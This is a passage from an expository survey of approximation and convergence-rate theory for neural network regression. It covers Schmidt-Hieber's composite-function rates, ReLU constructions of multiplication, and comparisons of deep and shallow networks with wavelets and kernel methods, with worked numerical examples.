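provided that Δₙ, the gap between the sample error that the training method reaches and the smallest in the class, is no larger than a similar quantity. With L of order log n, the bound becomes φ_n log³ n. If Δₙ is larger, then the excess risk lies between two constant multiples of Δₙ. A training method therefore reaches the fast rate, up to logarithms, if and only if it nearly minimises the sample error over this class. The empirical risk minimiser does so by definition, but Schmidt-Hieber leaves open whether gradient descent does.

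The published theorem requires the depth L to be at least the sum, over all levels i, of log₂(4 max(t_i, β_i)) · log₂ n, but this condition is not quite right. In a correction dated October 2023, Schmidt-Hieber and Vu multiply the term for level i by (β_i + t_i)/(2β_i* + t_i). The original proof used the same grid size and accuracy at every level of the chain, whereas the corrected proof chooses them separately for each level. The new condition is weaker whenever β_i* is more than half of β_i at every level, which holds when all the later levels are at least 1-smooth. The constants in the theorem also depend on the constants hidden in its conditions. The rate does not change.

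The user does not have to know which inputs belong together. The depth requires only upper bounds on t_i and β_i, and the width can be n. Only s has to match the rate, and in practice the user would have to choose it by trial on held-out data. Not knowing the grouping requires little extra data, because the estimation error depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. There are about 10^44 ways to sort 64 inputs into pairs, but the natural logarithm of that number is about 101. The theorem does not address the computation needed to find the minimiser, since it assumes that the minimiser is found.

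### A tree with 64 inputs

For example, a function f might combine 64 inputs in pairs, combine the 32 results in pairs, and continue for six levels until one number remains. If each of its 63 components is 2-smooth, then t_i = 2 and β_i* = 2 at every level, so the rate is n^(−4/6) = n^(−2/3). If f is assumed only to be 2-smooth in its 64 variables, the minimax rate is n^(−4/68) = n^(−1/17).

| Regression function of 64 inputs | Rate | Examples for an excess risk of 0.01 |
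|---|---|---|
| 2-smooth, no other structure | n^(−1/17) | 10^34 |
| Tree of 2-smooth functions of four variables | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Sum of 2-smooth functions of one variable, fed into a ½-smooth function | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Tree of 2-smooth functions of two variables | n^(−2/3) | 1,000 |
| Sum of 2-smooth functions of one variable | n^(−4/5) | 316 |

The last column ignores constants and logarithms, which can greatly increase the number of examples needed. If each of the 63 components in the binary tree added its own error of n^(−2/3), the number would rise from 1,000 to about 500,000. Restoring the factor log³ n, with all constants still set to 1, would raise it from 1,000 to about 800 million. Schmidt-Hieber thinks that the log² n part of this factor is probably an artefact of the proof, and later work supports this. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional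 functions* reduces the logarithmic factor for this tree to (log n)^(2/3), which lowers the requirement to about 9,100. All of these numbers are still far smaller than 10^34.

For the six-level binary tree and n = 1,000, the theorem's original condition requires 180 hidden layers and the corrected one requires 120. The network needs many more layers than the tree has levels because most of the layers do arithmetic inside each component.

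### Why no estimator can do better

Schmidt-Hieber's lower bound reuses the small-pyramid argument that gives the minimax rate for smooth functions. He takes the slowest level of the chain, which has t variables, smoothness β and effective smoothness β*. The earlier levels pass t of the inputs to it unchanged. At this level, he places pyramids of width h and height h^β on a t-dimensional grid, each either present or absent. Each later level l, with smoothness β_l, raises its input to the power min(β_l, 1), so the pyramids are h^(β*) high at the output.

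The earlier calculation then applies with β* and t instead of β and d, so the excess risk of the best estimator on the hardest function is at least a constant times φ_n.

The bound assumes that the input density lies between two positive constants, and that no component function takes more variables than the original input or any earlier level's output contains. Without the second condition, the minimax rate is hard to determine, and rewriting the composition can sometimes give a faster rate. When both conditions hold, the empirical risk minimiser over deep networks is almost rate-optimal on the composite class.

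### How ReLU layers multiply

The upper bound depends on showing that a small ReLU network can closely approximate any composite function. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, and piecewise linear methods are usually rate-optimal only up to smoothness β = 2. For smoother functions, the approximation has to capture curvature, which requires products of the inputs. The key step is therefore to approximate the product of two numbers with ReLU units.

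The construction, which Schmidt-Hieber sets out in the supplement, starts from the curve x(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1. Define the tent function

T_k(x) = min(x/2, 2^(1−2k) − x/2) = σ(x/2) − σ(x − 2^(1−2k)),

which takes two ReLU units. T_1 rises from 0 at x = 0 to ¼ at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T_2 to the output of T_1 folds the tent and gives two tents of height 1/16. Each further layer doubles the number of tents and divides their height by four. The sum of the outputs of the first m layers equals x(1 − x) at every multiple of 2^(−m) and is straight in between.

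At x = 0.3, for instance, five layers give

0.15 + 0.05 + 0.00625 + 0.003125 + 0.000390625 ≈ 0.20977,

and the true value is 0.21. The error after m layers is at most 4^(−m−1), although Schmidt-Hieber needs only the weaker bound 2^(−m). The accuracy improves so quickly because composing functions multiplies the number of straight pieces. A shallow ReLU network with N units has at most N + 1 pieces in one variable, so it would need about 2^m units to do the same.

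Multiplication follows from an identity. Writing g(u) = u(1 − u),

xy = g((x − y + 1)/2) − g((x + y)/2) + (x + y)/2 − ¼.

For x = 0.8 and y = 0.4, the right-hand side is g(0.7) − g(0.6) + 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.21 − 0.24 + 0.35 = 0.32. The resulting network has m + 4 hidden layers of six units each, and its output is within 2^(−m) of xy. With twenty layers, the error is below 0.00002. To multiply r numbers, a network multiplies them in pairs, then multiplies the products in pairs, and so on, which takes about m log₂ r layers.

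All the weights in these networks lie between −1 and 1. Networks with a smooth activation function usually approximate the square of a number by taking differences of the function's values at nearby points and dividing by a small number, so greater accuracy requires ever larger weights. Schmidt-Hieber considers the bounded weights an advantage of ReLU networks, since the weights of trained networks are rarely large.

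### From products to the rate

Once a network can multiply, it can compute polynomials, and polynomials approximate smooth functions. To approximate a β-smooth component of t variables, Schmidt-Hieber divides its input space into about N small cubes and uses the component's Taylor polynomial in each. The Taylor polynomials contribute an error of about N^(−β/t), and the imperfect multiplication adds about N·2^(−m). With m of order log n, the multiplication error is negligible, which is why the depth has to grow with log n. The network has about N log n non-zero weights.

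The next step is to join the small networks, running components at the same level in parallel and feeding the output of each level into the next. The networks may have different depths, but since σ(σ(u)) = σ(u), extra ReLU layers can pad the shallower ones without changing their non-negative outputs. The effective smoothness β_i* describes how errors propagate through the later levels, so a level with N cubes per component contributes about N^(−2β_i*/t_i) to the squared approximation error.

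Finally, the standard bound on the excess risk adds the estimation error, which is about N/n up to logarithms. Balancing the two terms as for smooth functions gives N = n^(t_i/(2β_i* + t_i)) and an excess risk of n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)). The exponent does not depend on the input dimension d because the network divides only the t_i-dimensional spaces on which the components act into cubes, not the full d-dimensional input space.

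The constants are large here too. For a 2-smooth component of two variables, the proof bounds the number of non-zero weights by 440,625·N(m + 6). With N = 15 and m = 10, the bound is about 106 million weights for one function of two variables, though a smaller network would surely suffice.

### Wavelets cannot use the structure

A fast rate for deep networks is only an advantage if other methods are slower. Schmidt-Hieber compares them with wavelet estimators on functions of the form

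f(x) = h(x_1 + … + x_d),

where h is a β-smooth function of one variable and β ≤ 1. Addition costs nothing, so the deep network's rate is n^(−2β/(2β+1)) up to log³ n. Wavelet estimators cannot converge faster than n^(−2β/(2β+d)), which is the rate for β-smooth functions with no structure at all. With ten inputs and β = 1, these rates are n^(−2/3) and n^(−1/6). An excess risk of 0.01 then takes 1,000 examples for the network and 10^12 for wavelets, again without constants and logarithms.

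The proof bounds the excess risk from each wave in the basis separately. Keeping a wave means estimating its coefficient from noisy data, which adds at least 1/n to the excess risk, while dropping it adds the square of the true coefficient. Whatever set of waves the estimator keeps, its excess risk is at least the sum, over all waves, of the smaller of these two amounts.

If h oscillates with a wavelength of about 2^(−j), then f oscillates throughout the cube, and about 2^(jd) wavelets of that scale have coefficients of the same size, roughly 2^(−j(2β+d)/2). When 2^j is about n^(1/(2β+d)), the square of each coefficient is about 1/n, so each wavelet adds about 1/n to the squared error whether the estimator keeps it or not. The total squared error is therefore about 2^(jd)/n = n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

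The bound therefore holds even when the coefficients to keep are chosen optimally with full knowledge of f. Choosing them after seeing the data, as thresholding does, can improve on it by at most a constant factor, because the noise in each estimated coefficient is typically about 1/√n. Each wavelet in the basis is a product of one wavelet per coordinate, so a function that oscillates along the diagonal of the cube takes many of them to represent. The theorem covers only wavelet estimators in this basis. An analyst who knew that only the sum of the inputs mattered could add them up and smooth in one variable, and statisticians have built classical estimators for structures of this kind.

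### Smooth activation functions

Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality*, proved a similar result for networks with smooth, S-shaped activation functions. They had in mind technical systems built from modules, where each module uses only a few measurements or a few outputs of other modules. In their class of functions, called generalised hierarchical interaction models, every component is β-smooth and takes at most d* numbers, and each level may add up K such components. The lowest level may use d* weighted sums of all the inputs instead of d* single inputs.

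Their estimator reaches the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d*)) times log³ n. Kohler and Krzyżak had earlier established this rate only for β ≤ 1, so with d* = 5 it was at best n^(−2/7), compared with n^(−2/3) when β = 5. The rate is optimal up to the logarithmic factor for β ≥ 1, because the class contains all β-smooth functions of d* inputs.

The building block is a sparse network with two hidden layers. It nearly vanishes outside a chosen cube, like the two-layer cube detector in Lin's proof, but inside the cube it behaves like a Taylor polynomial, which lets it use β > 1. Stacking these blocks gives two hidden layers for each level of the model. The activation function must have enough non-zero derivatives at some point to imitate a polynomial, which excludes ReLU. Schmidt-Hieber's class is more flexible in another respect, since the number of variables and the smoothness may differ between levels,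 so one rough or complicated level need not set β and d* for the others.

Bauer and Kohler also tested their estimator on simulated data, with 100 or 200 examples. On a composite function of ten inputs, with 200 examples and little noise, its error was 3% of the error from predicting a constant. On the same scale, the best competitor, a fully connected network with one hidden layer, had an error of 24%, and a method based on radial basis functions had 67%. The advantage disappeared on functions without much composite structure. For the exponential of the length of the input vector, radial basis functions had an error of 1% and their estimator had 6%.

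These simulations are weak evidence about rates. For one composite function, Bauer and Kohler plotted the error against sample sizes from 100 to 560 on logarithmic scales. The slope was −1.28 for their estimator, −1.17 for the network with one hidden layer and −1.10 for radial basis functions. All three errors fell faster than 1/n, which Bauer and Kohler attributed to the small samples and did not expect to last.

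### Networks without a limit on non-zero weights

Both theorems need networks in which most connections are absent. Kohler and Langer (2021), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, showed that the rate does not require this sparsity. Their estimator minimises empirical risk over fully connected ReLU networks, restricting only width and depth. Either the width stays fixed while the depth grows as a power of n, or the depth grows only like log n while the width grows faster.

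In the fixed-width version, which Kohler and Langer also present in a published discussion of Schmidt-Hieber's paper, the depth is of order n^(t/(2(2β+t))), where β and t are the values for the slowest component. The excess risk is at most φ_n log⁴ n if every component is at least 1-smooth. For the binary tree with 64 inputs, the depth and the number of weights both grow like n^(1/6), which is 10 for a million examples, ignoring constants. The number of non-zero weights in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem grows much faster, like n^(1/3) log n.

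So few weights are enough because the logarithm of the covering number grows with the number of weights times the depth, which here is of order n^(1/6) × n^(1/6) = n^(1/3). The class is about as large as before, but more of its size comes from depth. In the *Rejoinder*, Schmidt-Hieber (2020) doubted that such extremely deep and narrow networks are very relevant to practice. To approximate functions this efficiently, the weights have to jump when the target function changes slightly, which might make learning unstable.

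*Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) gives more freedom in network shape, allowing any combination of width and depth whose product is of the right size. Its logarithmic factor is also smaller, which matters at realistic sample sizes. For β = 1 and ten inputs without further structure, a bound of n^(−1/6) log⁴ n starts to fall only once n exceeds 10^10, whereas the new bound falls from n = 3 onwards.

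### Inputs of low intrinsic dimension

The same paper extends the composite class to include components that take many variables, provided their inputs lie on a set of low dimension, as in Chui, Lin and Zhou's theorem. It uses the Minkowski dimension, under which a set has dimension k if the number of cubes of side ε needed to cover it grows like ε^(−k). A curve has dimension 1 and a surface has dimension 2, however many coordinates describe their points.

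Each component in the new class has its own smoothness β and intrinsic dimension k, the dimension of the set on which it acts. The excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is then at most of order

(log n / n)^(2β/(2β+k)),

taken at the component with the largest ratio k/β. All components must be at least 1-smooth. The class includes Schmidt-Hieber's (for such smoothness), where k is simply the number of variables, and also smooth functions on a single low-dimensional set.

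The dimension matters at every level, not only at the input. Suppose that 64 measurements depend on two underlying quantities and that the first level of a function computes 32 features from the measurements. A 1-smooth function cannot raise the Minkowski dimension of a set, so the features lie on a set of dimension at most 2. If the second level combines all 32 features, its rate for β = 2 is therefore n^(−2/3), rather than the n^(−4/36) = n^(−1/9) that 32 dimensions would give.

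The hard part of the proof is storing the Taylor coefficients. A grid with M cubes per side has M^d cubes, but only about M^k of them meet the low-dimensional set. The network has to retrieve the coefficients for those cubes, and there is no simple way to number them. The paper solves this by projecting the cubes' corners onto a line so that they stay separated, then packing the positions and coefficients into the base-3 digits of a few numbers, which later layers unpack. Because the proof uses only the number of cubes at the scale of the target accuracy, the result still holds for inputs that lie near a low-dimensional set but not exactly on it, provided the deviations are small enough.

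Yara and Terada (2026) extended the analysis of composite and low-dimensional structure from regression to Poisson processes, which describe events such as taxi pickups scattered over time or space. They estimate the intensity, the average frequency of events at each point, given covariates such as the weather. For composite intensities, deep networks fitted by maximum likelihood reach nearly minimax rates, and their architecture need not mirror the composition. In simulations, the networks outperformed kernel estimators in most settings, although kernels designed for curved surfaces remained competitive in some. The networks also predicted held-out data better than a kernel estimator on recordings of neurons responding to visual stimuli.

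### How the constants depend on the dimension

The constant in Schmidt-Hieber's bound depends on d in an unspecified way, and the bound holds only once n exceeds a threshold that also depends on d. If the constant grows exponentially with d, the bound does not remove the curse of dimensionality, even though d does not appear in the exponent of the rate. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in a published discussion of his paper, where they also expressed doubts about sparsity and computation.

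Their example is the additive model, one of the simplest composite functions. In Schmidt-Hieber's representation, the last level adds d numbers. The proof treats this sum like any other component of d variables, approximates it on a grid, and assigns it a smoothness of about βd so that it does not slow the rate. The approximation theorem, however, needs at least (β_i + 1)^(t_i) cubes for a component at level i, and the network has only about n^(t_i/(2β_i* + t_i)) of them. The argument therefore works only if n is at least

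(β_i + 1)^(2β_i* + t_i)

at every level, which for the sum is far more than d^d. With ten inputs and β = 2, the sum has t = 10 and smoothness 20, and the threshold is 21^50, or about 10^66 examples.

The threshold comes from approximating a sum with a grid, which is unnecessary because a network can add numbers exactly. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves suggest one fix, which is to add the numbers in pairs. This replaces one component of d variables with log₂ d levels of two-variable components.

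Schmidt-Hieber gives another repair. Build d separate networks, one for each function f_i, each with about N log N non-zero weights and an error of order N^(−β). Put them side by side and let the output layer add them. The combined network has about dN log N weights and an error of order dN^(−β). Schmidt-Hieber concludes that the excess risk is at most of order

d n^(−2β/(2β+1)) log³ n,

as long as d is at most a power of n. For ten inputs and β = 2, without the constant and the logarithms, an excess risk of 0.01 then needs about 5,600 examples.

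The bound in the sketch grows slightly faster than linearly in d. Squaring the error dN^(−β) gives a factor of d², and with the best choice of N the bound grows like d^((2β+2)/(2β+1)), which is d^1.2 for β = 2. If the inputs are independent, the dependence is linear because the errors of the d networks partly cancel. The dependence is polynomial in both cases, so the objection fails for additive models.

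For other composite functions, the size of the problem depends on the largest number of variables in any one component. In the binary tree with 64 inputs, every component has t = 2 and β = 2, so the same formula gives a threshold of only 3^6 = 729 examples. If a component combined 30 variables in a complicated way, the slow rate and the enormous constants would both return, and neither repair would help.

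In *Deep nonparametric regression on approximate manifolds*, Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2023) derived bounds for the empirical risk minimiser that hold at every sample size and have constants that are polynomial in the dimension instead of exponential, but the rate is slower in some settings. According to *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, the 2023 bounds for general low-dimensional sets fall short of the optimum by a power of the network's size. That paper reaches the optimal power of n but does not track its constants, and it notes that constants in results of this type usually grow exponentially with the dimension and the smoothness.

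## The case that learned features matter more than depth

In Schmidt-Hieber's comparison with wavelets, the deep network has many layers and learns its features using the outputs, whereas the wavelet basis is the same for every data set. Under the third view, learning the features accounts for most of the network's advantage, and one hidden layer is enough to gain it.

The function h(x₁ + … + x_d) from that comparison is an example. If training aligns all the units of a shallow network with the diagonal of the cube, the network becomes a flexible function of the single number x₁ + … + x_d. A kernel method has features that point in every direction, and training can only reweight them.

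### Two ways to charge for weight

Theorists compare two function spaces built from the same units. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, writes a function as a mixture of infinitely many ReLU units. The inner weights and shift of each unit form a vector of fixed length, so the possible units are the points of a sphere. A mixture gives each point a positive or negative weight.

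The variation norm of f is the smallest total absolute weight of any mixture that produces f. For a network with m units of this fixed length, the norm is at most |c₁| + … + |c_m|. The functions with a finite variation norm form the variation space of shallow ReLU networks.

The kernel space uses the same mixtures with a different penalty. The units are spread evenly over the sphere, the mixture is described by a density p, and the penalty is the average of p² instead of the average of |p|. This is the infinite-width version of fixing the inner weights at random values and fitting only the outer ones, which gives kernel ridge regression.

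The variation norm and the kernel penalty differ when f is a single unit. The variation norm of f is then at most 1. A density p can only approximate the unit, by concentrating on a small patch of the sphere around it. If the patch covers a fraction ε of the sphere, and p is 1/ε there and 0 elsewhere, the average of |p| is 1, but the kernel penalty, which is the average of p², is 1/ε. With one input, a patch within 0.1 radians of the unit covers 3% of a circle, and the penalty is about 31. With ten inputs, the patch covers about a hundred-billionth of the sphere, and the penalty is about 80 billion.

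A better choice of density can reduce this penalty, but it still depends on dimension. Bach shows that the variation norm of a function of one projection, h(w·x), does not depend on d. In the kernel space, some functions of one projection have infinite norm even with about d/2 derivatives. The kernel space contains every function with at least (d + 3)/2 bounded derivatives, and considering only functions that vary in one direction does not substantially relax this requirement.

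Weight decay, which many practitioners use in training, is directly linked to the variation norm. It penalises the sum of all squared weights. Doubling a ReLU unit's inner weights and halving its outer weight leaves the output unchanged but can change the penalty, which is smallest when the size of the outer weight equals the length of the inner weight vector. For example, a unit with an outer weight of 8 and inner weights of length 2 has a penalty of 64 + 4 = 68, while the equivalent unit with 4 and 4 has a penalty of 32, twice the product of the two. Weight decay therefore amounts to a penalty on the sum of these products, which is the variation norm for units of length one.

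*Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Parhi and Nowak, 2021) builds on this equivalence. The best fit over the whole variation space, with its norm as the penalty, is a shallow network with at most n − d − 1 units plus a linear term. A sufficiently wide shallow network with weight decay therefore solves the infinite-dimensional problem, provided that training reaches a global minimum. Kernel ridge regression also reduces to finitely many terms, but the inputs alone determine its n kernel functions, whereas a network must learn its units.

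*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) explains that, with one input, the variation norm depends on the sum of the absolute changes in slope, plus the slope and height of the function's straight pieces. A function can therefore bend sharply in a few places and be straight elsewhere. With d > 1 inputs, the space contains both very smooth functions, with d + 1 derivatives, that vary in all directions and rough functions, with only two derivatives, that vary in a single direction.

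### Shallow networks against linear estimators

For functions with a bounded variation norm, Parhi and Nowak prove that the shallow network with the smallest penalised error has excess risk of order

n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithms, and that no estimator has a better rate. They also prove that the excess risk of every linear estimator, including kernel ridge regression with any kernel, is at least of order

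n^(−3/(d+3)).

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The theorems do not specify how the constants depend on d, so only the comparison of powers is reliable.

| Input dimension d | Shallow network | Best possible for linear estimators | Examples for an excess risk of 0.01, network | Examples for an excess risk of 0.01, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−0.80) | n^(−0.75) | 316 | 464 |
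| 10 | n^(−0.57) | n^(−0.23) | 3,500 | 460 million |
| 100 | n^(−0.51) | n^(−0.03) | 8,700 | 10^69 |

A sampling argument explains why the network's rate approaches n^(−1/2) in high dimension. Suppose f is a mixture of units with total absolute weight V. If we draw K units at random, with probabilities proportional to their absolute weights, and average them with the right signs, the mean squared error is at most of order V²/K in any dimension. Fitting K units adds an estimation error of about K/n, so the two errors balance when K is about √n, and both are then about n^(−1/2). A sharper approximation bound, with squared error K^(−(d+3)/d), gives the exact exponent. Under this bound, the errors balance at about 400 units for ten inputs and a million examples.

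A rough calculation shows where the exponent for linear estimators comes from. It uses a small zigzag of height h and width h along one direction, constant in the others. The slope changes by about 1 at each kink, so the variation norm is about the same for every h. The mean square is about h² × h = h³. There are about h^(−d) clearly different zigzags, since there are about h^(−(d−1)) directions and 1/h positions in each.

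Suppose f is one of these zigzags. A linear estimator fixes its weights before seeing the outputs, so it cannot find out which zigzag is present and ignore the rest. It can estimate all h^(−d) coefficients, each of which adds about 1/n to the excess risk, or it can miss the zigzag, which adds h³. The two errors are equal at h = n^(−1/(d+3)), where both are n^(−3/(d+3)). With ten inputs and a million examples, there are about 41,000 zigzags and the excess risk is about 0.04. A learner that can search for the best-fitting zigzag has an excess risk of only about log(41,000)/n, or 0.00001.

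The hardest functions for an adaptive learner are mixtures of all the zigzags, each too faint to detect. Spreading the same norm over h^(−d) zigzags gives each a mean square of h^(2d+3). They become undetectable when this equals 1/n, and together they then contribute an error of h^(d+3) = n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), which is the network's rate. Parhi and Nowak give more careful proofs and use ridgelets, which are wavelets that vary in only one direction, for the linear bound.

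With one input, the gap is small and not specific to neural networks. Adaptive splines, which choose where to place their breakpoints, and wavelet estimators that keep only the large coefficients also reach n^(−4/5). The successful methods all choose their features after seeing the outputs, and none has more than one hidden layer, which supports the view that adaptivity matters more than depth.

Parhi and Nowak also show the gap in plots. On a function that oscillates quickly in some places and slowly in others, a cubic smoothing spline, which is a kernel method, either flattened the fast part or followed the noise in the slow part. The shallow network fitted both parts. In two dimensions, a smoothing method called the thin-plate spline did as well as the network on a sum of three Gaussian bumps but worse on a triangular wave in a random direction. They chose the penalties by hand to show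 the effect, so the plots illustrate the theory but do not measure the gap.

The theorem's main assumption is that training finds a global minimum of the penalised error. The same guarantee may not hold for other minima, as the title of *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) suggests.

### Functions of a few directions

The clearest examples in favour of this view are multi-index models, functions that depend on the input only through a few weighted sums of its coordinates:

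f(x) = φ(u₁·x, …, u_s·x),

where s is much smaller than d and the learner does not know the directions u₁, …, u_s. A house's price might depend on ten measurements only through two combinations of them.

Bach bounds the excess risk when the target f is a 1-smooth function φ of s directions in a d-dimensional input. For a shallow network with limited variation norm, the bound is of order √d · n^(−1/(s+3)) log n, where n is the number of samples. Without the assumption of few directions, it is of order n^(−1/(d+3)) log n. With d = 10 and s = 2, halving the bound takes 32 times as much data in the first case and about 8,000 times as much in the second, ignoring logarithms. Bach's bound for the kernel space stays at the slower rate even when f depends on few directions.

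These are upper bounds for a general class of loss functions, and Bach does not prove that the kernel method is that slow. He also does not give a fast algorithm. His method adds one unit at a time, and finding the best unit to add is NP-hard for ReLU, so an efficient algorithm for that step is unlikely to exist. He leaves open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the improved sample complexity.

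Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, calculate the test error of kernel methods. They let the input dimension d and the sample size n grow together, which suits problems with hundreds of input variables better than the usual theory with fixed d. Their inputs have s relevant directions, each with variance r², and d − s irrelevant directions, each with variance 1. The kernel must be smooth and depend only on the inner product x · x′ of its two inputs. This covers the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth, if the activation function is smooth enough.

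The result depends on an effective dimension,

D = the larger of s and d/r².

If n lies between D^ℓ and D^(ℓ+1), well away from both ends, kernel ridge regression learns only the best degree-ℓ polynomial approximation to f. Its excess risk comes from the part of f that the polynomial leaves out. Learning each further degree requires D times as much data.

The simulations use d = 1,024 and s = 16. If all directions have the same variance, then r = 1 and D = 1,024. Ignoring constants, learning the quadratic part of f then takes about a million examples, and a polynomial of degree four takes about 10^12. If the relevant directions have 64 times the variance of the others, then D = 16, and a polynomial of degree four takes about 65,000 examples.

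The number of examples the kernel needs depends on the full input dimension because the kernel treats all directions alike. With 1,024 inputs, there are about 525,000 products of two inputs, and a kernel that depends only on x · x′ penalises them all equally. It has to estimate all of their coefficients, although f uses only a few combinations. When the inputs vary mostly in the relevant directions, the kernel gives those directions more weight without having to learn them from the outputs.

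Ghorbani and colleagues prove only an approximation result for the network. The best shallow network with about s^ℓ units captures f up to degree ℓ + 1, regardless of d and of how the variance is distributed. For degree four and s = 16, this takes about 4,000 units, compared with about a billion for a linearised network with random inner weights and inputs of equal variance. The theorem does not cover how many examples the network needs to find these units. For the simplest case, a target that is itself a single unit, they cite earlier proofs that gradient descent needs only about d log d examples and that kernel methods fail with any number of examples polynomial in d.

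The effective dimension may explain why kernels sometimes do well on images, whose pixels vary mostly in smooth, low-frequency patterns that also determine the label. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small pictures of clothing. Kernels and a shallow network had similar accuracy on the original images, but the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the network's as high-frequency noise was added.

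More recent experiments agree in part. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found that networks beat their tangent kernels by orders of magnitude on multi-index functions when given more than about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the two performed about equally well up to about 10,000 examples.

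Göring and colleagues also show that the amount of feature learning is a poor guide to its value. They measured how much a network's tangent kernel changed during training, both with the true labels and with randomly shuffled ones, from which a network can learn nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, the measure did not distinguish the two. On a family of artificial functions it did, but rescaling the network's output removed the difference and left the error on new data almost unchanged. Features that change more during training are therefore not necessarily better, and the case for learned features depends on whether they match the regression function.

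### Noisy gradient descent on a shallow network

Bach analyses the exact minimiser, as do Parhi and Nowak. *Benefit of Deep Learning with Non-Convex Noisy Gradient Descent* (Suzuki and Akiyama, 2020) instead analyses a training algorithm and compares it with every linear estimator. Despite the title, its theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, although Suzuki and Akiyama expect the technique to extend to more.

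The regression function is a wide shallow network whose units have fixed scales that shrink from one unit to the next. The learner is a network of the same form. At each step, the algorithm moves the weights down the gradient of the penalised error, shrinks them slightly and adds a little random noise. The noise lets the weights escape from poor local minima. After enough steps, their distribution is close to the Bayesian posterior, which weights each network by its prior probability and its fit to the data. Suzuki and Akiyama bound the excess risk of the trained network.

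The network's rate depends on how fast the scales shrink but not on d, while the lower bound for linear estimators approaches n^(−1/2) as d grows. With ten inputs and one choice of scales, the network reaches n^(−3/4), while no linear estimator can do better than about n^(−2/3). The lower bound rests on a convex-hull argument, which shows that a linear estimator does no better on a class of functions than on the class of all their averages. Suzuki and Akiyama do not need a penalty that favours few units, so sparsity is not the only source of the advantage.

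The gap is narrower than Parhi and Nowak's, partly because the class of functions is smaller. Running time is a more serious limitation, because the noise has to shrink as n grows to reach these rates, and the number of steps could then increase exponentially with n. Anyone can run the algorithm, but the theorem does not guarantee that it finishes in a reasonable time.

### A gap in the other direction

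When the inputs lie in a bounded region, the variation space contains every function in the space of the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), as well as others. Kumar, Parhi and Belkin (2025), in *A Gap Between the Gaussian RKHS and Neural Networks*, prove that this fails when the inputs can lie anywhere in d-dimensional space, because some functions then have a finite norm in the Gaussian kernel's space but an infinite variation norm.

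Their construction adds up Gaussian bumps of heights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with centres so far apart that the bumps hardly overlap. The squared kernel norm is then about

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …,

which never exceeds 1.65. The variation norm charges for the heights themselves instead of their squares, and the sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …

grows without limit. It is about 7.5 after 1,000 bumps and 14.4 after a million. The centres also have to be far apart when viewed from many directions, so that the units that build one bump cannot cancel the cost of another. The proof covers odd d.

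Kumar and colleagues present this as a case in which kernel methods can do strictly better than neural networks. However, they compare norms and do not derive rates in n. Parhi and Nowak's guarantee does not apply when the variation norm is infinite, but this does not show that a shallow network would learn the function slowly. Ganguli and Constantinescu cite the result as a gap in the opposite direction from theirs. They add that on a bounded domain the Gaussian kernel's space lies strictly inside the tangent kernel's.

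The result changes little for most regression theory, which assumes bounded inputs. But it rules out the claim that adaptive features are always at least as good as fixed ones. Which learner has the smaller norm depends on the function and where the inputs lie.

### Which deep-network results need depth

Several of the results for deep networks need only one hidden layer. One is the comparison with wavelets on functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is β-smooth and β ≤ 1. A shallow ReLU network with N units, all with weight vectors parallel to (1, …, 1), approximates h to within about N^(−β). It has N(d + 2) parameters, so the standard bound gives an excess risk of order n^(−2β/(2β+1)), up to logarithms and a factor that depends on d, which is the same power of n as for the deep network. The gap between the deep network and wavelets therefore comes from the network's ability to choose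 a direction.

The same reasoning covers 1-smooth functions of s unknown directions. Bach shows that N units approximate them to within about N^(−1/s), up to a logarithmic factor, which leads to the rate n^(−2/(2+s)). This reasoning also covers additive models, where each group of units can depend on one input. For β above 2, however, it gives shallow ReLU networks no better rate than for β = 2, the usual limit of piecewise linear methods. Deep ReLU networks avoid this limit by approximating multiplication, but a shallow network with a smoother activation function might avoid it too.

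Some results that assume inputs of low intrinsic dimension do not even need adaptive features. Ghorbani and colleagues use their notion of effective dimension to show that a fixed kernel benefits when inputs vary mostly in a few directions, and Chui, Lin and Zhou's network for curved surfaces is a linear estimator. Ganguli and Constantinescu also use a network with one hidden layer when they report a large advantage over the tangent kernel on sparse parities (products of a few inputs, each equal to 1 or −1).

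Functions with several non-linear steps, such as the tree with 64 inputs, are different. The tree depends on more than a few directions, and its components have only two derivatives, far fewer than the 65 that would guarantee that it lies in the variation space. Smoothness alone guarantees only a rate of n^(−1/17), compared with the n^(−2/3) proven for the deep network. But no good rate has been proven for shallow networks on such functions, so crediting the gap to depth would require a proof that no shallow network learns them at the faster rate.

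Such a proof would have to address functions like the sawtooth. Composing a tent function with itself L times gives a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) teeth. According to Ganguli and Constantinescu, the variation norms of the L layers add up to at most 6L, which is 60 for L = 10. As a shallow network, the same function has 1,023 kinks, and its slope changes by 2,048 at each one, for a total of about 2.1 million.

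Parhi and Nowak bound the excess risk at order C^(2/5) n^(−4/5) for one input, n examples and a norm of at most C, so the number of examples needed for a given error grows like √C. For an excess risk of 0.01, the bound gives about 460,000 examples for this norm, compared with 316 for C = 1, and each further composition doubles the number. This is an upper bound, so a shallow network might need fewer. Ganguli and Constantinescu's exponential lower bound is for the tangent kernel and does not apply to a shallow network that learns its inner weights.

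## Which competitor a deep network has to beat

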